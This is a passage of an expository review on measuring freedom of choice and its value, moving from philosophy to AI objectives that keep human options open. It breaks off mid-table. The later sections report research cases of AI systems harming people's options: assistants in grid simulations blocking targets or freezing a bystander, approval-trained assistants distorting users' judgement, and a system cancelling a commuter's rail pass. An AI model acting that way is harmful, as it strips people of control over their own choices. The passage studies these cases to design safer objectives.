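Costella thinks we can keep using Bob's actual preferences if we ask a different question about them. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she holds that choice is valuable partly because it lets people express what they care about, which they can do only if they could have chosen something else. An unchosen option adds to this value if it meets three conditions.

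First, the person must be able to compare the option, all things considered, with her favourite. Second, she must not be indifferent between the two. Someone who is indifferent between an espresso and an americano reveals nothing about herself by picking one. Third, the option must not be worse than her favourite in every respect she cares about. Being beaten to death fails this condition, because no way of weighing Bob's concerns would lead him to choose it over a fulfilling life.

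Farming and medicine pass all three tests, both before and after Bob changes his mind. On the leading accounts of adaptive preferences, people like Bob give some of their concerns more weight than before, or misjudge how to balance them, but the options still rank the same on each concern. Bob therefore still has a reason to choose medicine, based on something he cares about. Both careers count, so {doctor, farmer} scores 2 and {farmer} scores 1 on both his old and new preferences.

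Costella's test needs less information than Binder's, because we only have to know whether any of Bob's concerns favours the unchosen option over his favourite. But it also counts more options. Suppose medicine is Bob's favourite and he could also work on a second farm, which is also outdoors but otherwise worse than the first. The second farm does not count on Binder's test, because it is never best, but it does on Costella's, because she compares it only with medicine, and Bob's love of the outdoors favours either farm over medicine. Ten nearly identical farms would count as ten options, which brings back the problem of near-duplicates.

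Costella also accepts that her method cannot handle a deeper kind of adaptation. A woman brought up in a conservative society may judge a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect she has learned to care about. The miniskirt then fails the third condition, even though banning it might well make her less free. Binder's procedure does not help her either, because it uses the same values.

### Does quality change the amount of freedom or its value?

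Carter and van Hees separate freedom from its value, so they see no need to repair the count for Bob. The ban took away one of his two careers, so he has less freedom of choice. His change of mind doesn't restore that option, though it may affect how much the loss matters to him.

Cote describes a political reason some liberals have for keeping quality out of the measure. They think a state that restricts what people may do should be able to justify this to them without relying on moral judgements they could reject. The other side can reply that a country protecting the most important freedoms seems to protect freedom better than one protecting the same number of trivial ones, and that a bare count misses this difference.

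Cote tries to accommodate both claims by measuring the value of freedom separately from its amount. On this account, an option is good enough if having it as an alternative always leaves a person responsible for what she does instead. A pleasant, fully paid holiday in New Zealand qualifies because someone who could have taken it has no excuse for doing wrong instead, whereas someone who tells a white lie to avoid a broken arm does have an excuse. This standard doesn't depend on which other options are available, so adding a helicopter cannot disqualify the train. Cote argues that a measure based on such options shows how valuable freedom is in itself, but that the quality of the options doesn't affect how much freedom there is.

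The case of Bob favours separating the amount of freedom from its value. We can say that the ban made him less free without knowing his values, tracing the history of his preferences or agreeing on what a reasonable person would want. Costella's claim is also consistent with this separation, since she says only that certain options add to a menu's value for self-expression and leaves open whether other options also add to freedom. We then need a second measure to explain why losing medicine is worse than losing a job that nobody would take. The rules that count reasonable options are better suited to that second task.

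### Measuring diversity and value together

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, prefer a single number. They score each option on several dimensions of welfare, such as speed and comfort for a journey. They take the region under a menu, which contains every combination of scores that some option in the menu equals or exceeds on all dimensions. The region under a single journey that scores 10 for speed and 3 for comfort is a rectangle 10 wide and 3 high.

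Each point a in the region has a value v(a) to the person, and a function φ determines how much weight points of that value receive. The measure adds up the weights over the whole region:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over the region under A.

If φ gives every point the same weight, the result is the size of the region, but if φ rises steeply, the result depends mostly on the best options.

Fayard and colleagues compare three menus. They define an option's value as the sum of its two scores. The first menu contains only (10, 3). The second contains eight options, (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1). The third contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

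| Weight given to a point of value v | One option | Eight options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |

Each menu comes first on at least one line. Fayard and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people differ in how much they care about variety compared with getting the best result. They leave the question of which φ a given person would use to later work.

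The measure treats near-duplicates better than the counting rules do. An option that barely improves on an existing one adds only a thin strip to the region, and one that is no better on any dimension adds nothing. So being allowed to hop home adds nothing for someone who can walk, and a second car that differs only in colour adds nothing unless colour is one of the dimensions.

But on the last line of the table, a menu that offers no choice ranks first. A single option that scored 10 on both dimensions would rank above all three menus under every φ, because the region under it contains the regions under the others. The method counts every combination of scores below those a person can reach, as though she could choose any of them. Someone whose only train is fast and uncomfortable cannot choose a slower one, so most of the region under her menu represents journeys she cannot make.

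## Whether having more options is valuable in itself

A measure that ranks a menu with one superb option above every other menu is mistaken only if having a choice has value apart from what the chooser gets. Hardly anyone denies that extra options are useful as a means to other things, but whether freedom of choice also has intrinsic value is disputed. Sen, Carter and Isaiah Berlin have held that it does. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it has none, because the conditions such a value would have to meet contradict one another.

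### Fasting and starving

In lectures published in 1985, Sen compared two starving people. One has no food, and the other could eat but refuses to for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is in a better situation overall because he could have eaten.

The comparison is flawed because the second person is doing what he most wants to do and the first presumably isn't. The indirect-utility rule can explain that difference without giving any value to choice. We can remove the difference by supposing that both are believers who want to go without food today, and that one of them happens to have an empty larder. By the indirect-utility rule, they are then equally well off. Anyone who still thinks the believer with food is better off must value the option of eating for some reason other than its use.

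One reply is that the outcomes differ. Only someone who could eat can fast, so the believer with the empty larder is just going hungry. If fasting and going hungry are different outcomes, standard theory can rank one above the other without also valuing the menu. Sen himself noticed this. But as Gustafsson points out, we can tell the two outcomes apart only by knowing what each person could have done instead. The option of eating still explains why one situation is better, even though it is now part of the description of the outcome.

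Even so, the example does not fully support the claim that more options are better. Going hungry counts as fasting because of one particular alternative, eating, and adding a second kind of bread would not make it more of a fast.

### Five conditions and a contradiction

In Gustafsson's own example, a person may be able to buy an insurance policy, go without it, or get it free. Buying it reduces her risk and going without saves her money, so a rational person might prefer either. But every rational person would prefer the free policy to both.

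Let A ≽ B now mean that the freedom of choice A offers is at least as valuable in itself as the freedom of choice B offers. Gustafsson argues that if freedom of choice has intrinsic value, this ranking should meet five conditions.

- Value of rational diversity: if a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Insignificance of dominated options: adding options to a menu does not improve it if the menu already contains something that every rational person must prefer to all of them.
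- Harmlessness of expansions: if A contains everything in B, then A ≽ B.
- Parity of no-choice situations: no single-option menu is better than another.
- Transitivity, in the usual sense.

The insurance options make these conditions inconsistent in four steps.

1. {free} ∼ {buy, skip, free}. Adding the other two options to {free} does not make it worse, by harmlessness, or better, by insignificance.
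2. {buy, skip, free} ≽ {buy, skip}, by harmlessness.
3. {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}, by rational diversity.
4. Therefore {free} ≻ {buy}, by transitivity.

But neither {free} nor {buy} offers any choice, so step 4 contradicts parity.

Several rules for ranking menus avoid the contradiction, each by violating a different condition. For the third line of the table, suppose the free policy is worth 10 to the person whatever she turns out to want, and she is equally likely to value buying at 8 and skipping at 2 or buying at 2 and skipping at 8.

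| How we score a menu | {free} | {buy} | {buy, skip} | All three | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Insignificance of dominated options |
| Number of options that are best in the menu on some reasonable ordering | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Harmlessness of expansions |
| Expected utility when future preferences are uncertain | 10 | 5 | 8 | 10 | Parity of no-choice situations |
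| The same score for every menu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Value of rational diversity |

Gustafsson rejects rational diversity, the only one of the five conditions that requires some menus to differ in value. The other four can all hold even if every menu has the same value. In his view, then, freedom of choice is valuable only as a means.

Robert Sugden put two general objections to Gustafsson. The first is that the same method might lead us to conclude that democracy has no intrinsic value either, since Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting rule meets a short list of attractive conditions. Gustafsson accepts that conclusion, but he also doubts that we have reason to accept one of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second objection is that if nothing has this intrinsic value, we can hardly trust our intuitions about how it would behave. Gustafsson replies by comparing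 his argument to the problem of evil, in which an atheist reasons about what a good and all-powerful God would do.

### Jones and Sugden's earlier theorem

Jones and Sugden had found a similar contradiction in 1982. They accepted that single-option menus have equal value and added two principles: a new option improves a menu if a rational person might prefer it to everything already there, and it does not improve the menu otherwise.

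Their example is a prisoner whose cell the guards used to lock at night. Now they leave it open but will shoot him if he comes out. Staying in the cell is better than getting shot, so adding it to {get shot} improves that menu:

{stay, get shot} ≻ {get shot}.

Since {get shot} ties with {stay}, the set {stay, get shot} ranks strictly above {stay}. But no rational person would prefer getting shot to staying, so adding the option of getting shot should not improve the set {stay}.

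Gustafsson thinks a defender of intrinsic value can easily answer this version. Being able to stay in the cell is much better than being shot, but the prisoner may have gained a better outcome without gaining any valuable freedom of choice. For this reason, rational diversity applies only when a rational person could prefer either option, as with buying or skipping insurance.

Jones and Sugden thought that the phrase "freedom of choice" covers two ideas, and they did not conclude that such freedom lacks intrinsic value. We may value a menu because it can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or because it requires the person to make a significant choice. Sugden later illustrated the difference with a dental operation. Suppose one version is painful and another has side effects. Adding a version with neither drawback satisfies patients' preferences better, but leaves them with nothing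 difficult to decide. Each principle seems right under one of the two ideas, and we slip from one idea to the other as we read down the list.

Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns if we combine both kinds of value into one overall value. But he has to show that this overall value would satisfy all five conditions. The ability to satisfy many preferences gives {free} an advantage over {buy}, contrary to parity. The need to make a significant choice gives {buy, skip} an advantage over the full menu, contrary to harmlessness. The overall value could therefore violate either condition, so his argument depends on his separate defence of each.

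### Which condition to reject

A defender of intrinsic value can hardly give up rational diversity, but she might restrict it to sufficiently good options, since Joseph Raz holds that only these contribute to the value of autonomy. Gustafsson answers that we can improve all the options without changing how they compare with each other. It also doesn't help to say that two options are too few for a valuable choice. The same four steps lead to a contradiction if we replace {buy, skip} with any larger menu that does offer a valuable choice, so long as some further option is better than everything on that menu.

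The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that dominated options, which are worse than another available option, can still matter. He values making a difference in the world, and he holds that someone who turns down nine inferior options is responsible for nine refusals as well as for what she accepts. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, also thinks that deliberately forgoing a worthless option can add to a person's autonomy. Gustafsson gives the counterexample of an employee whose employer lets her swap her salary for any lower one. Nobody presses her to accept, and she ignores the offer. She has many more options to refuse, but it is hard to see what is good about that. Hurka concedes that some gains in autonomy are not worth seeking.

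Gustafsson also has a more general argument that {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}. Adding two more free policies to {free} adds nothing of value if they differ from the first only in ways no rational person would care about. Changing these two so that one costs money and the other provides no cover turns the menu into {buy, skip, free}. Both changes make an option worse, and making options worse cannot improve a menu.

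This last move is open to question, because making the near-duplicates worse also makes them more different from each other. Gustafsson replies that the attributes that matter, in Nehring and Puppe's sense, are safety and costing nothing, and the free policy already has both. He does not count being risky or expensive, because then each pay cut would add valuable variety to the employee's menu. This answer works for anyone who values variety only in good features, but it gives Hurka no reason to change his mind, since he values the refusals themselves.

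Someone else might deny that adding options is always harmless. If a valuable choice needs at least two options that a rational person could choose, adding the free policy removes the value of the choice between buying and skipping. Costella's account of self-expression implies the same, since none of the person's concerns favours buying or skipping once the free policy is available.

To test this view, Gustafsson supposes that the free policy is very slightly better than each person's favourite of the other two options, and that people feel strongly about whether to buy or skip. Adding the free policy would give everyone a tiny benefit but destroy a choice of substantial value. People would be worse off overall for getting another good option, even though they kept all the old ones. Gustafsson finds this conclusion strange from a liberal point of view.

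However, he does not find it unreasonable to prefer a valuable menu to a single option slightly better than anything on it, a related case from the philosopher Giuliano Pontara. In this case, unlike the earlier one, the person would lose her old options to get the new one.

Sugden accepts that the larger menu offers less scope for significant choice, and he suggests that hard decisions help people develop valuable faculties. Gustafsson replies that this would make hard decisions valuable as a means. Even if making them were itself part of a good life, which is a stronger claim than Sugden's, that would be a reason to value exercising choice. The person offered a free policy has still lost no freedom to choose.

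An example from Sen seems to count against parity. On a free Sunday, you would choose to read *Cymbeline*. Someone might instead order you to read it, or order you to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol. Sen finds it absurd to say that you are equally unfree under both orders. Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves any freedom of choice, so the two menus cannot differ in the value of that freedom. He suspects that Sen means a wider freedom, the freedom to lead the life one would choose.

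This is a good defence of parity, but it limits what the argument can show. If the freedom to lead the life one would choose is valuable in itself, {free} can be better than {buy}, and there is no contradiction. But that value does not require a choice, since the commuter whose employer always guessed right would have it too. Wall thinks a whole life like that would lack something, because the person would have no control over it.

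Matthew Kramer objects that no menu has only one option, because anyone who can perform an action can also refrain from it. Even someone being pushed along by an unstoppable wall can choose between walking and being passive. Gustafsson avoids the objection by allowing an option to be something that happens to a person, such as being pushed along by the wall. The set {free} then describes someone who gets the policy whatever she does.

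Transitivity is harder to doubt than the other conditions, although Puppe and Xu's rule violates it in some cases. In 2012 Pattanaik and Xu suggested that the weight we give to different attributes can depend on the person's values and on the norms of her society. If the weights change between comparisons, the ranking may be cyclic. Gustafsson answers that we can keep the person and the society fixed throughout the proof.

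Finally, a follower of Hume might deny that rationality ever requires one preference over another. Then the free policy would not dominate anything, so the proof could not start. But on this view we could not explain why a car with a defective gearbox adds nothing of value to a menu that already includes the same model in working order.

### When more options make people worse off

Harmlessness is a claim about the value of freedom, so it is compatible with extra options harming people in other ways. They may make a decision tiring or cause people to put it off. Gustafsson notes that such effects do not answer his argument against intrinsic value, since his proof needs only three options.

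The best-known evidence for these effects comes from Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop on two Saturdays and displayed either 6 or 24 jams, switching between the two every hour. Anyone who stopped received a voucher for a dollar off a jar.

| | 6 jams | 24 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who passed | 260 | 242 |
| Stopped at the table | 104 (40%) | 145 (60%) |
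| Bought a jar | 31 (30% of those who stopped) | 4 (3% of those who stopped) |

The larger display attracted more people but sold far fewer jars. About 12 per cent of the people who passed the small display bought jam, compared with under 2 per cent of those who passed the large one.

In a further experiment, Iyengar and Lepper let people choose a chocolate from 6 or from 30, or gave them one without a choice. They then offered payment in money or a box of chocolates. Of those who had chosen from 6, 48 per cent took the chocolates, compared with 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30 and 10 per cent of those who had no choice. By this test, people liked having some choice, but choosing from 30 was hardly better than having no choice.

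Later experiments often failed to find the same effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger menu was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied widely between experiments. In some, people did better with more options.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, tried to explain this variation using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that large menus are more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people are unsure what they like, and when they have to decide instead of just browsing. Options are easier to compare when one is clearly better than the rest. Gustafsson's free policy is such an option, so it should make the decision easier.

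Outside the laboratory, people may complain more often of having too few options than too many. Reutskaja, Cheek and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations*, surveyed more than 7,000 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. In most of these countries, more people reported having too little choice than too much, and having too little was more closely linked to dissatisfaction. A survey cannot show whether too little choice caused the dissatisfaction or the reverse, and people may not notice when choosing among many options tires them.

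All these studies measure what people buy, how satisfied they are, or how much choice they would like. If a shop adds 18 jams to the 6 it already stocks, a shopper who buys none could still have bought one of the original 6, so she is no less free, though she may be worse off. The evidence is therefore relevant to how many options a shop or a pension scheme should offer, but not to whether choice is valuable in itself.

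Temptation can also make a larger menu worse, even when the options are few and easy to compare. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give each option two numbers: u(x), for how good the person judges it to be in advance, and v(x), for how tempting it will be at the time. The value of a menu is

W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options in A. The first part determines what she will choose, and the subtraction represents the pull of the most tempting thing available.

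Suppose a commuter has resolved to cycle. The bicycle has u = 6 and v = 0, and the car has u = 2 and v = 3. On its own, the bicycle is worth 6 and the car 2. With both available, she still cycles, since 6 is more than 2 + 3, but having to resist the car lowers the menu's value to 6 − 3 = 3. If the car's temptation v rises to 5, she gives in, and the menu is worth 7 − 5 = 2, the same as having only the car.

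Their central axiom is set betweenness: if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B, where ≽ ranks menus by how much the person wants to have them. The combined menu ranks somewhere between the two original menus, so a larger menu can be worse than a smaller one. The commuter may reasonably ask a friend to hide her car keys because she does not trust herself with the option of driving, but she need not think that losing this option makes her more free.

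### Which options autonomy needs

Wall gives a more general account of when extra options are good for people. He takes autonomy, or living on one's own terms, to be part of what makes a life go well, and asks which options it requires. Autonomy plainly requires some options. Wall borrows from Raz the example of a man stuck in a pit with enough food and water to survive. However well the man reasons, he has too little to choose from to shape his own life.

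More options need not mean more autonomy, even if we count variety as well as number. People shape their lives partly by closing off options, as they do when they marry. If everyone should always have the largest and most varied set of options possible, marriage would be a mistake. Some options also entice people away from plans they care about. Wall's extreme example is the song of the Sirens, which nobody could hear and resist. But temptation sometimes introduces people to ways of life they come to value, so we cannot protect their autonomy simply by removing everything that might change their minds.

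Wall judges the quality of a menu by how well it suits the person's own outlook and by how good the options really are. How well it suits her outlook depends heavily on what she has already done. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs to be able to go on farming, which is the kind of option Wall calls vital. If competition drives small farms out of business, he may no longer have the options his autonomy requires, even though the rest of his town has plenty to choose from. Wall grants that keeping the farm going may be too costly, but thinks we should then admit that we are putting efficiency ahead of the farmer's autonomy.

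A vital option can even be immoral. Wall borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the story of Paul Gauguin, the painter, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks that having this option served Gauguin's autonomy, although no one owed him the opportunity.

On this account, options have more than instrumental value because having them is part of living autonomously. But their value depends on which options they are and who has them. The option of a new job may matter a great deal to one person, add nothing for another and distract a third from her plans, so no single ranking of opportunity sets could reflect their value to all three people.

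### Valuing freedom without valuing each option

Carter's position lies between the view that freedom is valuable for its own sake and the view that only particular options are valuable. The freedom to practise a religion has specific value if practising a religion is worthwhile. Carter (2021) explains in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that freedom has non-specific value if it is also valuable as freedom, independently of the particular things it allows people to do.

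Most people would like more money even when they have not decided what to buy, but few think money is valuable in itself. Freedom can be valuable in the same way to people who do not yet know what they will want. Non-specific value can therefore be instrumental, but need not be.

Carter uses the idea to explain why anyone should want to measure freedom. If freedom mattered only because of the particular things people can do with it, we could list those things and say how valuable each one is, and asking how free somebody is overall would add nothing. He credits the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka with seeing this. They concluded that the concept of overall freedom is redundant, while Carter concludes that we should measure overall freedom without weighting options by their value.

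Gustafsson's argument does not refute non-specific instrumental value. Dominated options are insignificant only if we know which options are dominated. If the free policy might turn out to be worthless because the insurer never pays, it is worth keeping the option of buying another policy. Parity is not a problem either, since {free} may well be more useful than {buy}.

Garnett lists several reasons for a state to value its citizens' freedom non-specifically. The state's judgements about what is worthwhile may be wrong, and even correct judgements are not knowledge if nobody can challenge them in practice. Everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living. Acting on one's own judgement may be part of a flourishing life. It may also be illegitimate to coerce people on grounds they could reasonably reject.

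Most of these reasons support having varied options more than having many options. Suppose someone is sure that a blue car is her best way to travel, but she might be mistaken. Having a train as another option protects her against that mistake better than having a red car does. Garnett also imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for the licence. Couples there have many marriage options, but these don't let them live in different ways, and their neighbours learn nothing from watching them.

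If freedom has value regardless of what it is a freedom to do, then the freedom to choose an option that is bad for the chooser should have value too. Intropi (2025) examines this claim in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, assuming that something improves a person's life only if it is good and she endorses it. He starts from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's argument that people are less likely to endorse what others force them to do. For example, someone locked in a room with her relatives at Christmas may come to despise a gathering she would otherwise have enjoyed. Being free to leave can therefore be good for her even if leaving would not be.

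The argument does not cover every option, however. Most people would go on valuing their lives even if they had no way to end them, so for them the freedom to kill themselves does nothing to secure endorsement. Intropi accepts this limit and turns to the evidence that alternatives give an observer. If a person exercises regularly when she could have spent the day in bed, we have better reason to believe that she endorses exercising than if she had no alternative. This applies to freedoms generally, but it benefits whoever wants to know how well her life is going, such as a government that would rather not question her about her attitudes. One acceptable alternative already provides much of that evidence, so the argument gives less support to offering her a tenth or a twentieth.

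## AI systems designed to keep human options open

An AI system with a fixed objective ranks opportunity sets by the indirect-utility rule. Suppose a system's only objective is to get a commuter to work as fast as possible. If a car is always fastest, {car, train} scores no higher than {car}, so the system will cancel her rail pass if the refund pays for a slightly faster car. It will keep the pass only if the train could serve the same objective later, for example when the car breaks down. It gives no weight to the chance that she will want to read on the way.

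A designer can avoid part of this problem by leaving the system uncertain about what the person wants. In an assistance game, the system learns her utility function from her behaviour, and until it has, option value gives it a reason to keep the train. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this assumes she has a true utility function that the system can identify. People's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit more than one set of goals. The reason for keeping the train also weakens as the system becomes more certain that she prefers the car.

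Training a system to win people's approval may not help either, since such a system may not leave their choices to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for those that risked distorting users' view of reality, or leading users to make value judgements that were not really their own or to act against their values. They report that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The finding is about people's judgement more than the number of their options, and the correlation does not explain why users liked these conversations.

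Some researchers have therefore tried to put the range of things people can do into the objective itself.

### Empowerment and reachability

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the later state of its surroundings:

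E = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which is how much we learn about one by observing the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, including random ones.

If k actions each lead with certainty to a different state, E = log₂ k. A commuter who can always get a train, a bus or a bicycle has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Two actions that lead to the same state count as one, and unreliable actions count for less. If she can order a car or a train but the dispatcher sends the wrong one 10% of the time, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

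*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out that when actions always have their intended effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. In that case, empowerment ranks menus exactly as the cardinality rule does, with reachable states as the options.

Other researchers sought to limit the damage a system may do while pursuing its objective. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises a system for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as the system doing nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020. It penalises a system for changing how well it could pursue a range of other objectives. Either penalty could stop the travel system from cancelling the rail pass.

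But both penalties concern what the system could do, not what the commuter could do. If a robot keeps her only car key and drives her wherever it decides, every destination is still reachable. None of her actions determines which one she reaches, however, and a measure of her empowerment would reflect that loss.

A different weakness of empowerment is that it counts states whether or not anyone could care about them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two things a robot could do for a person over three steps. The robot can block all four goals she might have and give her seven switches that do nothing useful. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can disable the switches and let her attain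 any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them. That gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximises her empowerment will give her the switches. It will still do so if only the final states are counted, though the gap narrows to 6 bits against 2.3.

### Assistants that empower their users

Empowerment can still be a useful guide where the choices a person faces do matter to her. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a coding assistant that suggests the next stretch of a program as someone types. Such assistants often write too much and make decisions that the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had written. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch that stayed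 above a chosen level of predictability, so it fills in routine code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

In a study with 18 participants, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the accepted characters. In tests with a simulated programmer, the average success rate on hard problems was nearly three times as high with this assistant as with one that had ordinary fine-tuning. The training method uses predictability as a rough stand-in for empowerment, so these results mainly show that programmers like an assistant that stops when they have a decision to make. They do not show that a system could safely use empowerment as its only objective.

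The programmer is also the only person in these tests. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its simulations, a user and a bystander move around a grid of 25 squares, each trying to reach a target that reappears elsewhere once reached. Boxes block their way, and an assistant can move the boxes. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's current goal and help with it. They measured whether the bystander had less influence over what happened than with an assistant that acted at random.

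The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on it. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, the goal-inferring assistant did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant using it had less reason to freeze them.

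The random baseline affects how we should interpret these percentages. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box where it is because the user's target never appears there. A random assistant sometimes moves that box, so leaving it alone counts as disempowerment. We might call this a failure to help rather than a harm. But blocking a target and freezing someone are clearly harms, even though neither assistant had an objective that opposed the bystander.

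Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer targets. An assistant that protects everyone's options therefore needs a way to weigh one person's options against another's.

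### Counting the goals a person can attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a measure of power that addresses both problems by counting goals instead of states and giving most weight to the people with the least power. They published it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* in August 2026, after a first version, Heitzig and Potham (2025). They were inspired by Sen's view that we should judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

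A goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which the commuter is on a train. For each goal g, the robot asks how likely she would be to attain it if she were pursuing it, given the robot's own behaviour and a model of how people act. Attainment now counts as 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

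- C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in state s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without g;
- otherwise C(s, g) = γ times the expected value of C in the next state.

If γ = 0.99 and she has a 90 per cent chance of being on a train two steps from now, but otherwise never will be, then C = 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this rule from axioms but say they chose the exact form because it was the simplest.

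Her power in state s adds up these values over all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

If the human can attain k goals for certain and at once, and no others, her power is log₂ k bits. The robot does not try to find out which goal she has.

This formula comes from a longer list of axioms about how power depends on the values of C.

- Neutrality: it does not matter which goals are attainable, only how attainable they are.
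- Power rises continuously and strictly with the attainability of each goal.
- Independence: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it does not affect which of them gives more power.
- Adding a goal that she cannot attain changes nothing.
- Reliability: power rises if a goal that is already more attainable gains what a less attainable goal loses.
- Delaying everything equally does not change the ranking of situations.
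- The powers a person has in two unrelated situations add up when she is in both at once.

The first four conditions let us rank situations by a sum with one term for each goal. The reliability axiom requires each term to rise more and more steeply with C, and the delay axiom makes it a power of C. The last axiom leads to the logarithm, because if she can attain k goals in one situation and m in another, there are km combinations, and log₂ km = log₂ k + log₂ m.

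Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0. That seems a reasonable way to treat uncertainty, but the exponent can also rank a person who has a choice below one who has none. Suppose a dispatcher sends the commuter the vehicle she orders 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. If the goals are "car" and "train", her power is log₂ (0.49 + 0.49), or slightly less than zero. Her neighbour, who gets a train whatever he orders, has a power of exactly zero. Empowerment, by contrast, gives the commuter 0.12 bits and her neighbour none.

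Empowerment and this measure of power can differ in less contrived cases too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a goal and people chose rationally. With ζ = 1, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test favoured agreement between the measures because the environments contained no useless switches.

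### Protecting the people with the least power

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people, with ξ > 0.

When ξ = 1, a person who can attain n goals adds 1/n to the sum, and a smaller sum is better. If two people can each attain two goals, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single goal, and so has no choice, the result is worse however many goals the other gains. Even if the other can attain a thousand, the sum is 1 + 0.001, which is still more than 1.

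This feature follows from the axioms Heitzig and Potham impose. One requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as an improvement. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population makes no difference. Higher values of ξ give more protection. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains to seven other people who started with two goals each could not justify reducing one person from two goals to one. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

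A robot with this objective would have a strong reason to free the trapped bystander in the grid. It would still face the conflict that Yang and colleagues found, since helping the bystander may disadvantage the user. The formula determines how much disadvantage is acceptable.

To account for the future, Heitzig and Potham add up discounted values over time in a way that penalises periods of low power and uncertainty about the result. The robot is then more likely to choose actions that raise long-term power, but it does not always choose the best one. They recommend this approach, which they call soft maximisation, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and a robot that maximised the measure might sacrifice whatever was missing.

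### How many options to offer

A robot that maximises empowerment will offer a person as many distinct outcomes as it can. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the best menu has a limited size, because people make more mistakes when they have more options.

Suppose a menu has k options, each of which attains a different goal. The robot's model is that a person picks the option she wants with probability

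p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Each of the k goals then has C = p, ignoring delay, so the best menu makes k·p^ζ as large as possible. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and so k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, k is about 19. The table shows how power changes with the size of the menu.

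| Options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power in bits |
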